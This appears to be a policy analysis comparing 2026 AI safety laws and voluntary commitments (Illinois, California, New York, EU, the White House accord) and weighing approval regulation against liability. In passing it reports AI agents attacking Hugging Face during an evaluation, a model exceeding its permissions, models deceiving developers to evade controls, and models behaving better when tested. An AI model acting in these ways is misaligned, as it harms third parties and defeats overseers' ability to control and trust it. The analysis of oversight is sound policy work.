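California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In September 2026, it added SB 813, which lets the state designate expert "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 doesn't require anyone to be audited.

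Federal oversight of advanced AI is voluntary for developers. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order signed in June 2026 that sets up a pre-release review of some frontier models, but only for developers that agree to it.

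In September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no legal force.

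| Rule | Who decides on release | Evidence due | Who reviews it | Sanction | Can a regulator reverse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer | Tests, risk assessment, documentation, incident reports | European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The act gives no such power |
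| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Safety framework, incident reports | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | The act gives no such power |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer | None, because audits are voluntary | Auditors that the state designates or registers | An auditor can lose its designation or registration | No |
| White House accord | Developer | No legal duty | External auditor and board committee | None | No |

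No rule in the table limits how many people a developer can serve at first. These laws therefore have no counterpart to the two-stage model, in which a regulator caps a pilot and then decides on wider release.

### What the audits cover

The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially met the act's requirements, which include following its own framework. A developer that carefully followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model was dangerous.

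The developer has a reason to promise little, since it writes the framework and can be fined for breaking it. A promise to withhold any model that fails a particular test is much easier to break than a promise to consider appropriate safeguards. The Illinois agency can assume the worst about a vague framework, like the buyers in Grossman's apple market, but it can't block the release.

The auditor's position also resembles that of auditors in Gujarat before the reforms there. The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The act prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year. The act doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or for a second team to repeat some of their work, both of which were part of the successful reform in Gujarat.

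A repeat check would be difficult in any case. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted material, but it can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing copies to protect trade secrets or security. It can also redact the report it sends to the state.

Employees may be a better source of information than visiting auditors, because someone who helped run a safety test is more likely to know that a bad result is missing from the report. The act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company.

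California's SB 813 resembles the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, but without the obligation to buy a regulator's services. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state until 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify and when they can lose their status. The main legal benefit for a developer is that, if someone later sues it, the fact that an audit took place according to a recognised standard is relevant to the case, though not decisive.

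This could backfire if courts paid more attention to the existence of an audit than to its findings. In the earlier example, the developer with assets of 60, a system with a risk of 0.3, and courts that trace half of all harm expects to lose 0.5 from release, so it holds the system back. If having an audit cut its chance of paying damages by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, its expected payoff from release would rise to 10 − 0.3 × (5 + 0.4 × 60), or 1.3. The developer would then buy an audit that cost less than 1.3 and release the system, although the system would be no safer than before.

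AB 1405 addresses auditors' incentives. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029. The public can report misconduct, and auditors that break the rules can lose their registration. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer afterwards.

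### Whether the fines are large enough

Suppose each unit in the running example is worth €10 million. The developer then gains €100 million from release, and a harmful system costs other people €950 million and the developer €50 million. If regulators trace half of all harm, the fine must be twice the harm to others, or €1.9 billion.

The next table assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine whenever it traces harm to a developer. Society would want release only when the risk is below 0.1.

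| Developer's global turnover | Maximum EU fine | Developer releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million | Any risk |
| €5 billion | €150 million | 0.80 |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 0.29 |
| €63 billion | €1.9 billion | 0.10 |

In the table, only a very large developer would face the right fine, and even that result probably makes the law look more effective than it is. A developer with twice the turnover may also gain twice as much from a release and do twice as much harm. Its maximum fine would then double, but so would the fine needed, so it would take the same risks as the smaller developer.

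The EU also fines developers for breaking the rules rather than for causing harm, so a developer that followed every rule and still caused a disaster would owe nothing under this provision. But a fine for skipping safety work can be much smaller than a fine for causing harm and still deter developers, as the earlier example showed. At this scale, any fine above €35 million is enough if inspectors catch half of the developers that skip the work. The EU can impose a fine of that size on any developer with a turnover above about €1.2 billion.

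In Illinois, by contrast, the fine alone would not make that work worth doing, even if the state caught every violation. Skipping the work would save a developer about €17.5 million, while the state could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with an EU maximum of 3% at that size.

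Small fines may be enough to make companies publish a report, because a report costs little and everyone would notice if it were missing. Such fines are much less likely to make companies pay for expensive safety work. The Illinois act leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims can still sue under ordinary law, but not for a violation of the act itself.

For a large developer, losing access to the EU market may be a greater threat than the fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that made a quarter of its sales in the EU, mostly from one model, could lose several billion euros a year if it had to withdraw that model there. The threat is credible only if the Commission is willing to take a product away from the European businesses that depend on it.

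### When regulators learn about an incident

The power to withdraw a system is worth much less if the regulator learns of the harm late. In the running example, suppose a developer releases its system to everyone and, if the system is harmful, the regulator withdraws it after a share w of the harm has occurred. If the benefits arrive at the same pace, society's expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90w, or 7 − 27w. This is positive only if the regulator acts before about 26% of the harm has occurred. To match the 5% pilot, the regulator has to act before about 10%.

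Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

A developer can take days to discover that its own AI probably caused an incident, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of that discovery, its report would have been due on July 23, twelve days after the attack began. Hugging Face knew about the attack first, so it helps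 that the Illinois act also lets members of the public report incidents.

An attack like this may not even count as a critical incident. Most of the act's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to bring out the behaviour. The Hugging Face attack came out of a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applied. A regulator that wants early warning should also ask for reports of near misses, because much of the harm may be done by the time an incident meets the stricter definition.

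### What developers have done voluntarily

If developers hold back dangerous systems anyway, weak laws matter less. The best recent evidence that they do is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model didn't reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

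Like Anthropic when it restricted the release of Mythos, OpenAI probably had much more at stake than the developer in the running example, because it had spent the summer dealing with the Hugging Face attack and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that a developer will hold back a product that could hurt its own business. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that works well for customers but is dangerous to everyone else.

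Outsiders also see a skewed sample of a company's decisions, because they hear about releases it cancels but seldom about worrying test results it decides to accept.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a developer to bind itself. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed this policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

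A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses loses sales and may prevent very little harm if a rival will release an equally dangerous system. Two countries that each expect the other to approve a system face the same problem. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when several companies are close together, which is when a pause matters most. The original pledge was never really a commitment in the economic sense, because Anthropic could change it when it became expensive.

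The Illinois law wouldn't have prevented this. It requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, employees and legislators can then at least see the change and respond.

The newest pledge came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An evaluator inside the company could see failed tests, discarded versions and internal arguments that published summaries omit.

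Whether embedded evaluators change any decisions will depend on the terms. An evaluator that reports only to the company gives the regulator no new information. If the company can choose the evaluator and end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Boeing's certification staff understood the 737 MAX better than the government did, but important information about it still got lost. Embedded evaluators would be more useful if a third party paid them, they could report directly to a regulator, and other evaluators repeated some of their tests. These arrangements are only promises, and there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

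### Whether AI could have its own FDA

Several people and organisations have called for a regulator that could refuse to approve AI systems. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this comparison and what makes drug approval work. Carpenter developed some of the FDA models described earlier.

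One definition of approval regulation is a combination of required tests and a veto based on the results. Each makes the other more effective. A firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than the firm is, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to decide. Most of the cost to firms comes from the tests rather than the decision.

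Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. The incentive to keep that goodwill might be stronger in AI, because a model can go out of date within months. When a company is about to ask the same agency to approve its next model, that approval matters much more to it than a small fine.

The first difficulty with applying this to AI is that the product can change after approval. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the experience of thousands of patients is evidence about the same product. Further training or a connection to new software tools can change the risk an AI model poses. A regulator has to decide when a modified model needs a new approval, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. Companies that build on someone else's model may also change its risks without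 having the information or expertise to test it properly.

The lack of endpoints is harder to solve. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, such as survival. Drug regulators know many of the possible harms, including liver damage, and how to detect them. If a drug injures the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If an AI model gave someone decisive help with a weapon once in a million conversations, evaluators would need about three million realistic test conversations to have the same chance of seeing it, and they would need to recognise it when they did.

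Evaluators often rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave badly. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests of financial institutions, which can only cover scenarios that someone has thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in actual use, a problem that doesn't arise with the molecule in a drug trial.

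An AI regulator may also be unable to see the trials, because developers can run their tests privately. Drug companies need permission to test a drug on people, and hospitals, funding agencies and outside scientists all know that a trial is happening. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do further studies once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do such studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but there is no comparable workforce for AI.

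Unlike a rejected drug, which usually goes unused and harms nobody, a rejected AI model can still be dangerous if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. A veto over release may therefore come too late, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, or for the data centre that carries it out. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies providing it could notice them.

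Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation didn't begin with all these conditions in place either. The American law of 1906 let the government remove drugs from the market but gave it no veto over new ones, and the FDA's later powers developed as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter rules for AI could similarly help regulators learn what to measure. In response to the fear that countries will compete by lowering their standards, Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulation was once more lenient than American regulation and later moved towards the stricter approach.

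Some of this learning has started since Carpenter and Ezell wrote. State laws now give regulators a definition of the product and, in Illinois, a list of the firms. The definition is still crude. The Illinois definition counts computing power used for later changes as well as for the original training, but a small, cheap change can remove a model's safeguards.

Progress on endpoints looks much harder. The FDA now often accepts a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour growth, because measuring survival would take too long. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon could serve as a surrogate for the harm itself. Researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but they can't check a capability test in the same way because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with. Carpenter and Ezell consider this lack of established indicators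 perhaps the greatest obstacle, and the state laws don't remove it.

### Whether the lighter rules are feasible

The alternatives to approval are not easy. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found technical and institutional problems with all four.

| Proposal | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Possible side effect |
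|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | The agency needs the expertise to check it | It may burden some firms disproportionately |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many registrations, and evasion | It may undermine independent evaluation |
| Licensing | It is hard to set standards without knowing the use | Supervision and enforcement | It may protect established firms |
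| Auditing | It is hard to find uniform criteria | Keeping auditors independent | It is expensive |

The Illinois law uses three of the four instruments and has several of these problems. It sets its threshold by computing power, which may not track risk. Its auditors must judge compliance with a different framework at each company. Agency staff will receive summaries of risk assessments, but it is unclear how many staff can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

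Guha and colleagues also warn that a rule can target the wrong thing. Their example is the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. This fear spread after a 2023 study in which students got chatbots to explain how to cause a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers. If that is right, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might prevent more harm than controls on AI models. The general point still holds, but the comparison doesn't tell us much about current models, which are far more capable than those of 2023.

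Goals can also conflict, and more specific rules make the conflict more obvious. Illinois wants to let the public see the audits but also protect trade secrets and security, so it lets the developer redact the report, explain the redactions and keep the full version. That may be the best available compromise, but the redacted parts could easily be the ones that matter most.

### Prior approval or liability

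The best argument for prior approval is that some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. Liability doesn't deter a company from risking damage far beyond what it could pay, and a regulator can't learn from a disaster that society doesn't recover from. Carpenter and Ezell prefer gradual learning, but they acknowledge this problem and concede that the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

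Supporters of some form of licensing have included Microsoft, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, and the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute. Altman also called for licences in 2023. Large AI companies' support for licences warrants a little suspicion, since Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will favour rules that keep out newcomers. But the arguments for licensing could still be right even if it benefits those companies, and Marcus and the campaign groups don't have the same commercial interest.

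The best argument for liability is that it avoids most of the problems Carpenter and Ezell identify. Nobody has to define the product in advance, choose an endpoint or decide whether a modified model is new. The developer, which knows the most about its system, weighs the risk and pays if it misjudges it. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer have suggested relying on courts, duties of care and self-regulation instead of a new agency. Their case is strong for harm that courts can trace and firms can afford, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's records, but weak for a pandemic.

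People can support both licensing and liability. The Future of Life Institute signed a call for licensing in 2023, and its 2026 model bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Shavell also thought using both was generally better. Illinois has gone further than any other state, but so far its law has no approval step and leaves liability unchanged.
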